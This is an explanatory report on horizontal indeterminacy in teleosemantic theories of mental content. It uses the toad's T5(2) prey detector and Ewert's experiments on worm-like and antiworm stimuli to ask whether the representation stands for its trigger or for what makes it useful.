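# Horizontal indeterminacy and the toad's prey detector: does a representation stand for what triggers it or for what makes it useful?

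## What is the puzzle about the toad, and what is horizontal indeterminacy?

Horizontal indeterminacy is a problem in the philosophy of mind for theories that try to explain in biological terms what a brain state represents. Such a theory may tie a brain state to an object in the world, such as a worm, but leave open whether the state represents the worm's shape and movement, the kind of animal it is, or its value as food. Philosophers have argued for decades about the stock example, the prey detector of a toad or frog.

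A toad hunts by sight. When something worm-shaped crawls past, certain neurons in its midbrain, the T5(2) cells, fire strongly, and the toad turns and snaps. In the wild, most things that trigger this response are edible. But if an experimenter pulls a small strip of cardboard past the toad, the cells also fire and the toad snaps at the cardboard. The puzzle is whether the toad has made a mistake.

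The toad missed a meal, but that alone doesn't mean its brain got something wrong. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knowing the odds, and loses, need not have believed anything false. Whether the toad's brain made a mistake depends on what the firing of those cells represents. The brain was wrong if the firing represents that a worm is there, but if it represents only that something small and dark is moving, the brain was right and the toad was unlucky.

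### Content and error

The content of a representation is what it represents as being the case, and it determines when the representation is correct or mistaken. In a review of *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), the philosopher Karen Neander's book on her theory of content, Martinez gives the example of a belief that it is raining in Barcelona, which is correct if and only if it is raining in Barcelona. Whether a belief is true therefore depends on both its content and how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) makes the same point with a belief that today is sunny. If that state had instead been a belief that today is hot, it might have been false in the same weather.

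A representation misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not hold. Many philosophers think that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. This does not require toads to have beliefs. Neander's theory covers only the representations involved in sensing and perceiving, including states much lower-level than anything an animal could think or report, such as those that track the orientation of edges in a visual scene.

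The simplest account of where content comes from is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. Cows reliably cause a certain state in people who look at them, so that state represents cows. The theory has trouble explaining error. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. We would normally say that the person's state has the content "cat" and is mistaken. But on the crude theory, paper is among the things the state represents, because paper caused it. The content becomes "cat or crumpled paper", which is true of the paper. The same reasoning makes any apparent error count as correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since the contents turn into lists joined by "or".

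The word "reliably" doesn't solve the problem for the toad or the frog, though it might seem to exclude the paper in the cat example, since paper seldom looks like a cat. Bergman (2021) points out in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that a stray BB gun pellet might very well set off a frog's detector reliably. On the crude theory, then, the toad's cells represent "worm or strip of cardboard", along with anything else an experimenter finds that reliably sets them off. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, makes the same objection to purely causal accounts in general, that they have to count prey dummies among the things the animal's state represents.

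Nobody holds the crude theory, but its failure shows that a better theory must distinguish the causes that fix a state's content from those that don't. It must do this without relying on what the state represents, because that is what the theory has to explain.

### Functions

Biologists already distinguish a trait's function from its other effects, which is roughly the distinction needed here. Every working heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most of the philosophers in this debate accept the selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts exist now because pumping blood helped ancestral animals to survive and reproduce, and the noise contributed nothing to this.

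Because the function depends on history, a trait can have a function that it is unable to perform. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, and a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. This gives a sense in which an organ is "supposed to" do something without anyone having supposed it. (There are other accounts. On the main rival, a part's function is its contribution to the working of some larger system under study, whatever the part's history. "Function" below means the selected-effects kind unless another is named.)

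Teleosemantics is a family of theories that apply this idea to representation. On these theories, a representation's content depends at least in part on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. In the toad, the producer is the visual machinery that runs from the eye to the T5(2) cells and makes them fire. The consumer is the machinery that responds to the firing by turning the toad and launching the snap. Both exist today because of what they did for earlier toads, so on a teleosemantic theory the content is a condition that held when they did it. If the cells fire when that condition does not hold, they misrepresent.

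This removes "or strip of cardboard" from the content. Bergman argues that even if pellets sometimes set off the detectors of ancestral frogs, snapping at pellets did nothing to sustain those frogs or their detectors, so pellets are not part of the content. The case for including cardboard in the toad's content is even weaker.

But it does not follow that the toad misrepresents the cardboard, because the strip may fit some other description of what the toad represents. The strip isn't a worm, but it is small, dark and moving, as were the worms that fed the toad's ancestors.

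### Three candidates for the content

Three answers have dominated the discussion of what the firing of the toad's T5(2) cells represents, and Garson lists them in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* Neander holds that it represents a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. Others hold that it represents a worm, and others that it represents something edible. These answers appear below as "small, dark, moving thing", "prey animal" and "food". All three were true together on the occasions that mattered to the toad's evolution, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual cases where some are true and others false.

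| The toad snaps at | If the content is "small, dark, moving thing" | If the content is "prey animal" | If the content is "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a worm | correct | correct | correct |
| a strip of cardboard drawn past it | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| a pellet rolling past | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| a sliver of meat dangled on a thread | correct | mistaken | correct |

The cardboard and the pellet distinguish the first candidate from the other two. The meat distinguishes "prey animal" from "food", because a sliver of beef is nourishing but is not an animal. A poisoned worm also distinguishes them, because it is a prey animal but is not good to eat. The pellet example comes from discussions of frogs, where the shorthand "small, dark, moving thing" is close enough. But Neander's exact wording for the toad requires an elongated object, so by that wording a toad whose cells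 fired at a round pellet would be mistaken.

All three candidates leave room for error. Some early writers rejected "small, dark, moving thing" because they thought the animal could then never be wrong, but if something large and looming set off the state, the state would misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. The candidates differ in how often errors occur and in which animals. If the content is "small, dark, moving thing", mistakes mostly come from damage or strange conditions, whereas if it is "food", a healthy toad makes one whenever it snaps at drifting debris.

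Bergman reports Martinez's earlier description of this trade-off. When the state occurs, "small, dark, moving thing" is the candidate most likely to be true. "Food" is true less often, but it is more useful to the animal when it is true, since a small, dark, moving thing could be a speck of mud.

People also disagree about which verdict on the cardboard is right, so we can't use it to settle the matter. Withrington notes that the 1959 study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, which made the frog famous, described frogs as "fooled easily" by small moving objects. An animal that has been fooled has presumably got something wrong. But nothing in the frog has broken down, since its visual system responded to the object just as it responds to a fly. Bergman observes that the main parties disagree about what a correct theory should predict here, as well as about which theory is correct. This is awkward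 because the field tests its theories largely on cases.

### Which property, and which link in the chain

Horizontal indeterminacy is the lack of a settled answer about which property of a single external object a state represents. In the toad's case, everyone in the debate assumes that the state is about the thing crawling past. They disagree over whether it represents that thing as small, dark and moving, as a prey animal, or as food.

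The distality problem is the separate question of which link in a causal chain a state represents. When a toad sees a worm, light bounces off the worm, an image forms on the retina, and signals travel along the optic nerve before the T5(2) cells fire. Any mechanism that responds to worms does so by responding to these later links as well. We therefore need to explain why the firing represents something out in the grass rather than a worm-shaped image on the retina.

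As with the three candidates, the answer affects whether the cells count as mistaken. Suppose that a large, distant object cast the same image on the retina as a nearby worm, and that the cells fired. They would be mistaken if they represent a small thing moving nearby, but correct if they represent the image. If they represent the image, cardboard that cast the right image would produce no error either. Hardly anyone wants to accept that the cells represent the image, since animals have to find their way around among objects, and a hungry toad needs prey rather than a retinal image.

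Garson tells the two problems apart by asking whether the disputants agree on which object is represented. If they agree on the object but disagree about which of its properties is represented, the dispute concerns what is here called horizontal indeterminacy. If they disagree about the object, they have a distality problem. The test is useful because some cases look like both, including one from the philosopher Peter Schulte. In his example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The toad's state could represent a red speck or a potassium-rich snack. Since the potassium causes the redness, the two are at different points in a causal chain, and Schulte treats the choice between them as a version of the distality problem. Garson disagrees, and on his own test he is right, because both sides accept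 that the state is about the insect and disagree only about whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium.

It is important to keep the two problems apart because a theory can solve one without solving the other. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that this is true of the theory of Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics. On her theory, a representation's content depends on what its consumer needs in order to do its job. Artiga's example is a dragonfly, which catches mosquitoes in flight. The system that steers the dragonfly needs a mosquito to be there, and a pattern of light on the dragonfly's eye is not enough, so the light is not part of the content. But the mosquito's being small, nutritious and not poisonous all helped to explain why catching it was good for the dragonfly, and Artiga sees nothing in Millikan's theory that singles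 out one of these properties as the content.

In this report, "horizontal indeterminacy" always means the question about properties, which one can picture as lying side by side in a single object, and "the distality problem" always means the question about links in the chain. Some of the literature uses "horizontal" the other way round. Garson reports that philosophers sometimes call the distality problem the "horizontal" problem, and he calls the question about properties the "vertical" one. Artiga uses both words as Garson does, and bases the distinction on Godfrey-Smith's 1989 paper *Misinformation*. Other authors divide the problems differently, and Neander's book distinguishes six problems about the determinacy of content, the last of which is distality.

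The animal also changes from one author to the next. Most of the older philosophical literature is about a frog and a fly, and draws, often loosely, on the study by Lettvin and colleagues. Neander moved the discussion to toads and worms after going through the neuroscience in more detail than philosophers had before. For most purposes, an argument about the frog also applies to the toad, with "fly" changed to "worm". But the trigger, meaning the property to which the state is causally sensitive, differs between them. Philosophers describe the frog's trigger as anything small, dark and moving, while for the toad it also matters how the object's shape is oriented to its direction of motion.

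## Why does natural selection not settle what the toad represents?

Teleosemantics rules out "worm or strip of cardboard" because snapping at cardboard never helped the toad's ancestors. But that history alone doesn't determine whether the toad represents "small, dark, moving thing", "prey animal" or "food", for two easily confused reasons: the three properties usually occurred together, and all three helped to cause the toad's success.

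Both reasons appear in an example that the philosopher Fred Dretske published in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north. Following the magnets takes the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths.

Dretske was looking for a simple natural case of misrepresentation, and this seemed to be one. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is less oxygen, they misrepresented it. But we can just as plausibly say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they were right all the way up. In the bacteria's normal surroundings the two directions coincide, and the bacteria reach the sediment by following the field. Dretske was mainly interested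 in the distality problem and did not separate it from horizontal indeterminacy, though later writers did.

### Properties that go together

Fodor (1990) supposed, unrealistically but only for the sake of argument, that in a frog's habitat every fly is a small, dark, moving thing, and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. The two properties are then coextensive, meaning exactly the same things have them. If snapping at flies was good for frogs, then snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally good, because these were the same snaps. We can describe the detector's function either way. But if the content depends on which description we pick, biology has not explained it. Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, quotes Fodor's summary that Darwin cares "how many flies you eat, but not what description you eat them under".

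Other versions of the argument compare "food" with "food or BB pellet". Before BB pellets existed, a frog would have snapped on exactly the same occasions whichever content its state had. Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, argues that the word "or" is a distraction. Long before there were pellets, some of the things that set off the frog's signal were nutritious and some were not. "Nutritious or non-nutritious thing that sets off the signal" just means "thing that sets off the signal". So the choice is between everything that triggers the state and only the triggers that are good for the frog.

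The usual reply to Fodor relies on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced in 1984. As Sober restates it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), there is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. There is selection *for* a trait only when the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes the child's toy that Sober used to illustrate the distinction. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, separated by two layers with holes in them, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger. A child puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes the toy. Only the small red balls reach the bottom, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of red balls. But there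 has been selection only for smallness, because their size let them through the holes. A small blue ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not.

A trait can therefore be selected for one of two properties that always occur together, such as a heart's pumping and thumping, and not the other, provided that only one of them helped cause its selection. Because functions depend on what a trait was selected for, they can also distinguish between such properties.

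Fodor did not accept this, and in later work he attacked the notion of "selection for" itself. He argued that only a Mother Nature with intentions, or laws that don't exist, could make it true that selection was for one of two coextensive traits and not the other. Sober replies that this would make nonsense of ordinary biology, in which researchers think they have excellent evidence of, for example, selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests. Fodor also conceded that a sorting toy selects for one property and not another because of how its mechanism works, and Sober asks why mechanisms in the wild could not do the same. Sober's argument seems stronger.

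Fodor also worried about properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if two such properties have different causal powers, they can play different parts in a history of selection. If they have the same causal powers, they are arguably one property, and there is nothing to choose between. This worry hardly matters for the toad, since a worm's shape and its food value clearly have different effects.

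### A chain of effects

Many defenders of teleosemantics thought that Sober's distinction also settled the content of the frog's state. They argued that the frog's detector would never have evolved if small dark things had not been flies, but that frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They concluded that the state represents a fly, because its link with flies is the more robust one.

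Philosophers have reached different answers with the same form of argument, which is one reason to be suspicious of it. Artiga reports that Kim Sterelny used it to reach "fly", while Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro reached "food", on the grounds that frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had not been food. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths extended the argument in 1995, adding that if food had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By that reasoning the frog represents "fitness-enhancing thing", and Artiga adds that every other animal with any representation would represent the same thing.

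Artiga argues that the argument only looks like Sober's. In Sober's toy, if we imagine changing only a ball's colour, the ball still reaches the bottom. But if we leave the frog unchanged and imagine that flies were not dark and moving, the frog starves. It also starves if the dark moving things are not nutritious. To get the desired result, we have to imagine a frog with a different detector, and how such a frog would have evolved depends on irrelevant matters, such as whether the alternative prey was poisonous or too fast to catch. Sober's test separates properties that caused an outcome from properties that merely accompanied those causes. It can't choose between being dark and moving, being a fly and being food, because all three were causes.

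Neander had explained in 1995 why this should be expected. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, natural selection in a population of antelopes favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape increased the antelopes' uptake of oxygen, which allowed them to move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer. Better nutrition made them more resistant to disease, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so they survived and reproduced more.

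On the selected-effects account, every effect in that list is a function of the altered haemoglobin. Each effect came about by means of the one before, and each helped to cause the selection of the trait. Reaching richer pasture is therefore a function, not a mere side effect like the thumping of the heart. The functions are nested, so the haemoglobin has the function of raising oxygen uptake, thereby getting the antelope to better grass, and thereby keeping it alive.

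In ancestral toads, the prey detector's T5(2) cells fired in response to worm-shaped moving things. This helped the toad turn and snap at them, which got it the food it needed to survive and breed. The object's shape and motion matter at the start of this chain, and its food value matters later. The detector was therefore selected both for responding to things with that shape and motion and for securing food.

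This problem would remain even if the properties were not coextensive. Suppose that many small, dark, moving things in the ancestral habitat were inedible, and that many edible things were pale and still. Toads would still have got food by responding to small, dark, moving things. The encyclopedia treats this as the more serious of the two difficulties, and the rest of the debate is about it.

### The same total under either description

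Martínez gives the problem a mathematical form in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. He imagines a creature with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes the creature grab and eat it. Most such things are peaches. The same mathematics applies to the toad, with "on" meaning that the T5(2) cells fire.

A mechanism indicates a property F if it is more likely to be on when F is present than it is in general, and this is no accident. For any such property we can draw up two tables with four entries each:

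- The *indication profile* gives the probability of each response when F is present and when it is absent. "On" with F present is a hit, "off" with F present is a miss, "on" with F absent is a false alarm, and "off" with F absent is a correct rejection.
- The *fitness matrix* gives the average effect of each of those four outcomes on the animal's fitness, written w below.

Combining them gives the *fitness contribution*, which is the average benefit of having the mechanism:

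FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on given F) × w(hit) + P(off given F) × w(miss)] + P(not F) × [P(on given not F) × w(false alarm) + P(off given not F) × w(correct rejection)]

In an invented case, a toad meets 100 objects. Of these, 45 are worm-like prey, 5 are worm-like drifting scraps, and the other 50 are neither worm-like nor prey. The toad snaps at all the worm-like objects and nothing else. Each prey animal is worth +10 to the toad, each wasted snap is worth −1, and ignoring an object is worth 0.

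| | Described as a prey detector | Described as a worm-shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 45, worth 10 each: 450 | 50, worth 8.9 on average: 445 |
| False alarms | 5, worth −1 each: −5 | none |
| Misses | none | none |
| Correct rejections | 50, worth 0 | 50, worth 0 |
| Total | 445 | 445 |

In the formula, the prey description gives 0.45 × 10 for the hits minus 0.55 × 1/11 for the false alarms, or 4.45 per object. The worm-shape description gives 0.5 × 8.9, which is also 4.45. The five wasted snaps count as errors under the first description and as hits that bring no food under the second, but they reduce the toad's fitness by the same amount either way. Martínez proves the general result for his peach example. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that fitness values add up and that every miss is equally bad. The two descriptions give the same total because the toad's fitness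 depends on what happened in each encounter, and relabelling an encounter doesn't change what happened.

The example also shows that Neander's problem can arise even when being worm-like and being prey are not coextensive, since in five cases out of a hundred here only one of the two properties is present.

Natural selection can favour toads that distinguish prey from scraps. A mutant toad that could recognise the scraps and leave them alone would score 450 instead of 445, and over time its descendants might take over. In this sense, Allen is right that not even the harshest critic of teleosemantics could doubt that natural selection is sensitive to the difference between things that are nutritious and things that merely set off the signal. But this is a comparison between two mechanisms that behave differently. It shows which toads will spread, not what the state of the ordinary, less discriminating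 toad represents.

The arithmetic refutes a simple theory that Martínez constructs for the purpose and calls Basic Teleosemantics. On this theory, a state represents F if the mechanism behind it has the function of indicating F. The mechanism has that function if ancestral mechanisms indicated F, if doing so contributed positively to fitness, and if this helps to explain why the mechanism exists today. Being prey and being worm-like both meet these conditions, as do many other properties. A more developed theory might avoid this result by using functions in a more specific way, as Neander's and Millikan's do, but then the extra principle determines which property is represented, and it needs its own defence.

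### Contents that sink and contents that climb

We could use two such principles, one for each table. The first is to choose the property with the cleanest indication profile, meaning the fewest misses and false alarms. For the toad, this favours "worm-like moving thing", which has neither. The second is to choose the property with the most clear-cut fitness matrix, in which hits are as valuable and false alarms as harmful as possible. This favours "prey" over "worm-like thing", because it raises the average value of a hit from 8.9 to 10. It is unclear how far to take either principle.

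If we look for the content with the cleanest profile, we tend to move from the object towards the animal's own nervous system. Suppose that every worm-like object casts a worm-like image on the toad's retina and that nothing else does. Then "worm-like image on the retina" also gets a perfect score, as does a pattern of activity in the nerve cells that feed into the T5(2) cells. If anything goes wrong between the object and the eye, these inner candidates will score better than the object. This is the *input problem*, and it leads back to the distality problem.

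If we look for the most clear-cut fitness matrix, the content shifts towards whatever benefits the toad. Suppose the +10 for each of the 45 prey animals was an average over 40 healthy ones worth +12 each and 5 infected ones worth −6 each. Described as a detector of healthy prey, the toad's mechanism has 40 hits worth 480 in total and 10 false alarms, with the infected prey contributing −30 and the scraps −5. The total is still 445, but a hit is now worth more and the average false alarm is worse. We could go on to exclude prey with a predator nearby, and then anything else that ever made a catch bad for the toad, until the content is just "something good for the toad". Martínez calls this the *output problem*.

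Either problem can take two forms. A theory may pick out a single content that is too low or too high to be believable, which Martínez calls an *adequacy problem*. Or several contents may tie for lowest or highest, which brings back the original indeterminacy. He allows that there may be fewer candidates than the mathematics suggests, because not every possible pair of tables corresponds to a real property in the toad's surroundings. He proposes building the content out of the whole cluster of properties instead of choosing one, while Bergman thinks teleosemantics could accept some indeterminacy as real. Anyone who wants to choose has to explain why the content stops at the object and not at the retina, if it depends on the trigger, or why it stops at food, if it depends on the benefit.

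## What did the experiments on toads find?

Applying a theory that ties content to the trigger requires knowing exactly what the trigger is, and "small, dark, moving thing" describes the toad's trigger only roughly. The evidence about toads used in the debate comes mainly from the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who in the early 1960s began studying how common toads (*Bufo bufo*) recognise prey.

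### The frog's "bug perceivers"

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues investigated what information leaves a frog's eye. Earlier researchers had mostly shone small spots of light on the retina. Lettvin's group instead placed a frog in front of a grey metal hemisphere 14 inches across and used magnets to move objects over its inner surface. Meanwhile, they recorded from single optic nerve fibres or from the ends of those fibres in the brain.

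The experimenters found four main kinds of fibre. Three respond, respectively, to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming light. The fourth kind, convexity detectors, respond when an object no more than about 3° across enters their part of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2°.) They do not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but they do respond if the square enters corner first. They did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, but fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. Objects lighter than their background had almost no effect unless they were thick enough to cast a shadow at the edge.

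Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". But in the same conclusion they said that a fibre measures how much a stimulus has of whatever quality excites the fibre most, and should be named after that quality. By that rule, these fibres, the convexity detectors, would be detectors of small, dark, curved, moving things. "Bug perceiver" describes what such things usually are in a frog's life. The recordings could not favour one name over the other, because they showed only which stimuli excited the fibres.

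The paper contains little about behaviour. It reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by motionless food, and will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. It also lists dangled meat among the things that fool a frog. Since meat is food, calling the frog fooled makes sense only if it was supposed to be looking for bugs.

Later research did not support the idea that the frog's eye contains a bug detector. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert recounts that the physiologists Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls measured the responses of retinal cells in detail and found no class of cells that picks out prey, either in the retina or further along the visual pathway. Ewert attributes his own success partly to working with common toads, which are much choosier than water frogs about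 the shape of what they chase.

### Worms, antiworms and squares

Ewert put a toad in a small glass vessel and moved pieces of black cardboard around it against a white background. A hungry toad that sees prey first turns towards it, then approaches, focuses on it with both eyes and snaps. Ewert counted the turns because a toad rarely turns towards something that lacks the features of prey.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, explain why the count is a usable measure. If a toad follows an object that circles it at a constant speed, then

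number of turns per minute × average angle of a turn = degrees the object travels per minute.

The objects moved at 20° per second, or 1,200° per minute. A toad that kept up with the object in turns of 40°, for example, would make 30 turns a minute, while one that often lost interest would make fewer.

The tests began with a black square with 2.5 mm sides, 70 mm from the toad's eye. The experimenters then lengthened one side to 2, 4, 8 and 10 times the original, which gave strips up to 25 mm long. A strip was "worm-like" when it moved along its long axis and an "antiworm" when it moved at right angles to that axis. The behavioural results are averages from 20 toads.

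Lengthening a worm-like strip made toads turn towards it more often, up to a limit. Lengthening an antiworm had the opposite effect, and the response fell steadily. Squares drew more prey-catching as they grew, with the best response at a side of about 10 mm, and then less. Toads avoided large squares, and might duck or jump away from them. To compare the two ways of moving a strip, Ewert and colleagues used the formula

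D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the average response to the strip as a worm and A the average response to it as an antiworm. A toad that turned 30 times towards the worm and twice towards the antiworm would score 28/32, or about 0.88. A score of 1 means that the toad responded only to the worm, and 0 means that it made no distinction.

Toads respond to how a shape is oriented relative to its motion. A horizontal strip is worm-like if it moves sideways and an antiworm if it moves up or down. Toads make this distinction whichever way the object is heading, at different speeds, and whether it glides or moves in steps. They also make it as soon as they leave the water, when they have not yet caught any prey because tadpoles are vegetarian.

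Toads pursue small squares, which complicates Neander's wording because it requires an elongated object. The response is graded, and elongation in the direction of movement increases it but isn't necessary for it.

### From the retina to the T5(2) cells

To find cells that might explain this behaviour, the researchers paralysed toads and recorded from single cells while strips crossed the visual field. Ewert and colleagues then compared how each class of cell's response changed as the strips got longer with how the toads' response changed. The table gives the correlation between each class's response curve and the toads' curve, where 1 would mean the curves had exactly the same shape.

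| Class of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for worm-like strips | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | pretectum | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The tectum is the main visual centre of the toad's midbrain, and the pretectum is a smaller region just in front of it. Every class of cell matched the toad's behaviour equally well for worm-like strips, so the classes differed only for antiworms, where the T5(2) cells matched it best. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the curves are averages over just five lengths and the R2 cells in the retina matched almost as well.

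Ewert proposed a circuit in 1974 that would produce this selectivity. It has three stages:

1. The three classes of retinal cell respond best to objects of different sizes, because each covers a different area of the visual field. The area is about 4–6° across for R2 cells, 8–10° for R3 and 12–16° for R4.
2. Signals from R2 and R3 cells go to the tectum and excite the T5(1) cells, which fire more as an object gets longer in its direction of movement. Signals from R3 and R4 cells go to the pretectum and excite the TH3 cells, which fire more as an object gets longer across its direction of movement.
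3. The T5(1) cells excite the T5(2) cells, and the TH3 cells inhibit them.

A worm-like strip therefore produces a lot of excitation and little inhibition, so the T5(2) cells fire strongly. When the same strip moves as an antiworm, the TH3 cells fire strongly and suppress most of the T5(2) response. A square excites both the T5(1) and the TH3 cells, so the T5(2) response is in between, like the toad's own response.

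No cell in this circuit has to store a picture of a worm. Each T5(2) cell covers a roughly circular area of the visual field, and the circuit compares length with width the same way in all directions, so it doesn't need separate detectors for each direction of movement.

### Recording from the brain, stimulating it and damaging it

Paralysed toads can't hunt, so Ewert's group later recorded from freely moving toads, using a miniature electrode holder fixed to the skull. In one test Ewert describes, a worm-like strip entered the area covered by a T5(2) cell at the side of the toad's visual field. The cell's firing rate rose steeply, and just after it peaked the toad turned towards the strip. Another T5(2) cell, covering an area in front of the toad, fired in a burst just before the toad snapped and went silent during the snap. When the strip crossed as an antiworm, the cell fired once or twice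 and the toad sat still.

The timing counts against a rival hypothesis from Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls that a frog does not recognise what it sees until it has reacted. The toad's T5(2) cells distinguish worms from antiworms before the toad moves. Toads also show the same preferences when they turn as when they snap, so they have already selected their prey by the first turn.

In paralysed toads, the tectal cells responded to the angle an object covered, as retinal cells do, but in freely moving toads they responded to the object's actual size, within limits. A 10 mm square covers about 6° at 95 mm away and more than 20° at 25 mm, but a toad that has started to hunt it keeps treating it as prey. This bears on the distality problem because the cells' firing in a freely moving toad depends on more than the size of the retinal image.

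Ewert also applied weak electric currents to toads' brains. *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, a bibliography of his group's work, dates his first such experiments to 1967. Stimulating the tectum near the T5(2) cells made a toad turn or snap towards a particular place, as if prey were there. The tectum contains a map of the visual field, and the electrode's position in it determined the place. Stimulating the pretectum made the toad duck, close its eyes or turn away. If the current in the tectum made the T5(2) cells fire, they misrepresented the scene on any of the three candidate contents, because nothing was there. But a current excites every kind of cell near the electrode, so these experiments can't show that T5(2) cells are enough to start a hunt.

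The best evidence for the circuit comes from damaging the pretectum. In one experiment, Ewert's group recorded from the same T5(2) cell before and after destroying part of the pretectum on the same side of the brain. Before the damage, an antiworm hardly affected the cell, and the toad ignored it. Afterwards, the cell fired a strong burst in response to the antiworm, and the toad turned to catch it.

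Toads with this damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee from anything. Some snap toward their own moving hind feet, much as frogs with a damaged thalamus do. If prey moves behind a fence, a healthy toad walks round the fence, but a damaged one bumps into it.

Burning out part of the brain could also cut fibres that pass through it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with kainic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares passing fibres. The effects were the same. The selectivity of the T5(2) cells therefore depends on inhibition from the pretectum, as expected from the circuit. The damage also made T5(1) cells more responsive to large objects, so it is harder to say how much of the change in behaviour was due to the T5(2) cells alone.

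### Pale objects and motionless food

Most of the tests used black cardboard on a white background, so they did not show whether the object has to be dark. When Ewert's group reversed the colours, toads hunted small white objects on a black background more than black objects of the same size on white, although this preference changes with the season. The most effective white square was about 6.3 mm, compared with 10 mm for the black one.

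Ewert and colleagues report that the direction of contrast doesn't affect the toad's ability to tell worms from antiworms. Ewert qualifies this in a later summary, where he says that the basic pattern is the same for white objects but that toads discriminate between their shapes less sharply.

Contrast also affects where toads aim. When a black strip moves like a worm across a white background, toads snap at the front end. When a white strip moves across a black background, they aim at the back end and usually miss, because the strip has moved on. Ewert suggests that toads aim at the place where the scene suddenly gets darker. This is the front edge of a black strip, where it covers the white background, and the back edge of a white strip, where the black background reappears.

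"Dark" therefore belongs in a description of the frog's convexity detectors, but not of what triggers prey-catching in the toad. To trigger it, an object needs to contrast with its background, and darkening seems to affect mainly where the toad aims. Neander's wording for the toad avoids the problem because it doesn't mention darkness.

The object also doesn't always have to move. Toads usually ignore small motionless objects and walk round large ones. But when a toad moves its head, the image of a motionless object slides across its retina, and the toad may snap at the object if it has the right shape and stands against a plain background. Against a textured background, such as a forest floor, the toad ignores the object, because the image of the background is moving too.

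If the cells represent a moving thing, some snaps by healthy toads must therefore be mistakes, because the object is still and only its image moves in the right way. Motionless food raises a different problem. A still worm is as nourishing as a crawling one, but the circuit doesn't respond to it unless the toad itself moves.

### Hunger, season and learning

T5(2) cells responded very weakly to the same strip in toads that had eaten their fill. They also responded weakly in the mating season, even in toads that had not eaten. At that time of year, males turn towards females to court them and do not catch prey, so an experimenter who counted turns in spring might be measuring courtship instead of prey-catching.

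When a toad was inattentive, the cells still fired somewhat more to worms than to antiworms, but too weakly to start a hunt. Attention seems to depend partly on the striatum, a region of the forebrain. When the researchers stimulated an inattentive toad's striatum, the toad responded to prey it had been ignoring. Stimulation did not lead to prey-catching if no prey was in sight. Toads with a damaged striatum ignored prey altogether.

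T5(2) cells fire less when the toad is full than when it is hungry, even though a strip is just as likely to be prey in both cases. Their firing therefore depends on the state of the toad as well as on the object. This complicates Ewert and colleagues' description of T5(2) activity as reflecting, to a good approximation, the probability that a stimulus fits the category of prey. Their description is a reasonable summary of tests in which only the strip changed.

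Toads can also learn to hunt things they would normally avoid. Ewert's group repeatedly offered toads a mealworm by hand. Toads normally flee from large moving objects such as a hand, but after training they tried to catch them, including the hand. When the researchers then damaged part of the ventromedial pallium, a forebrain region that corresponds to the hippocampus in mammals, the training lost its effect and the original preference for worm-like objects returned.

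Ewert's working hypothesis is that, after training, signals from the pallium reduce the pretectum's inhibition of the tectum, so T5(2) cells respond to a wider range of objects. If this is right, what triggers these cells can change within a toad's lifetime, while the history of selection that gave them their function stays the same.

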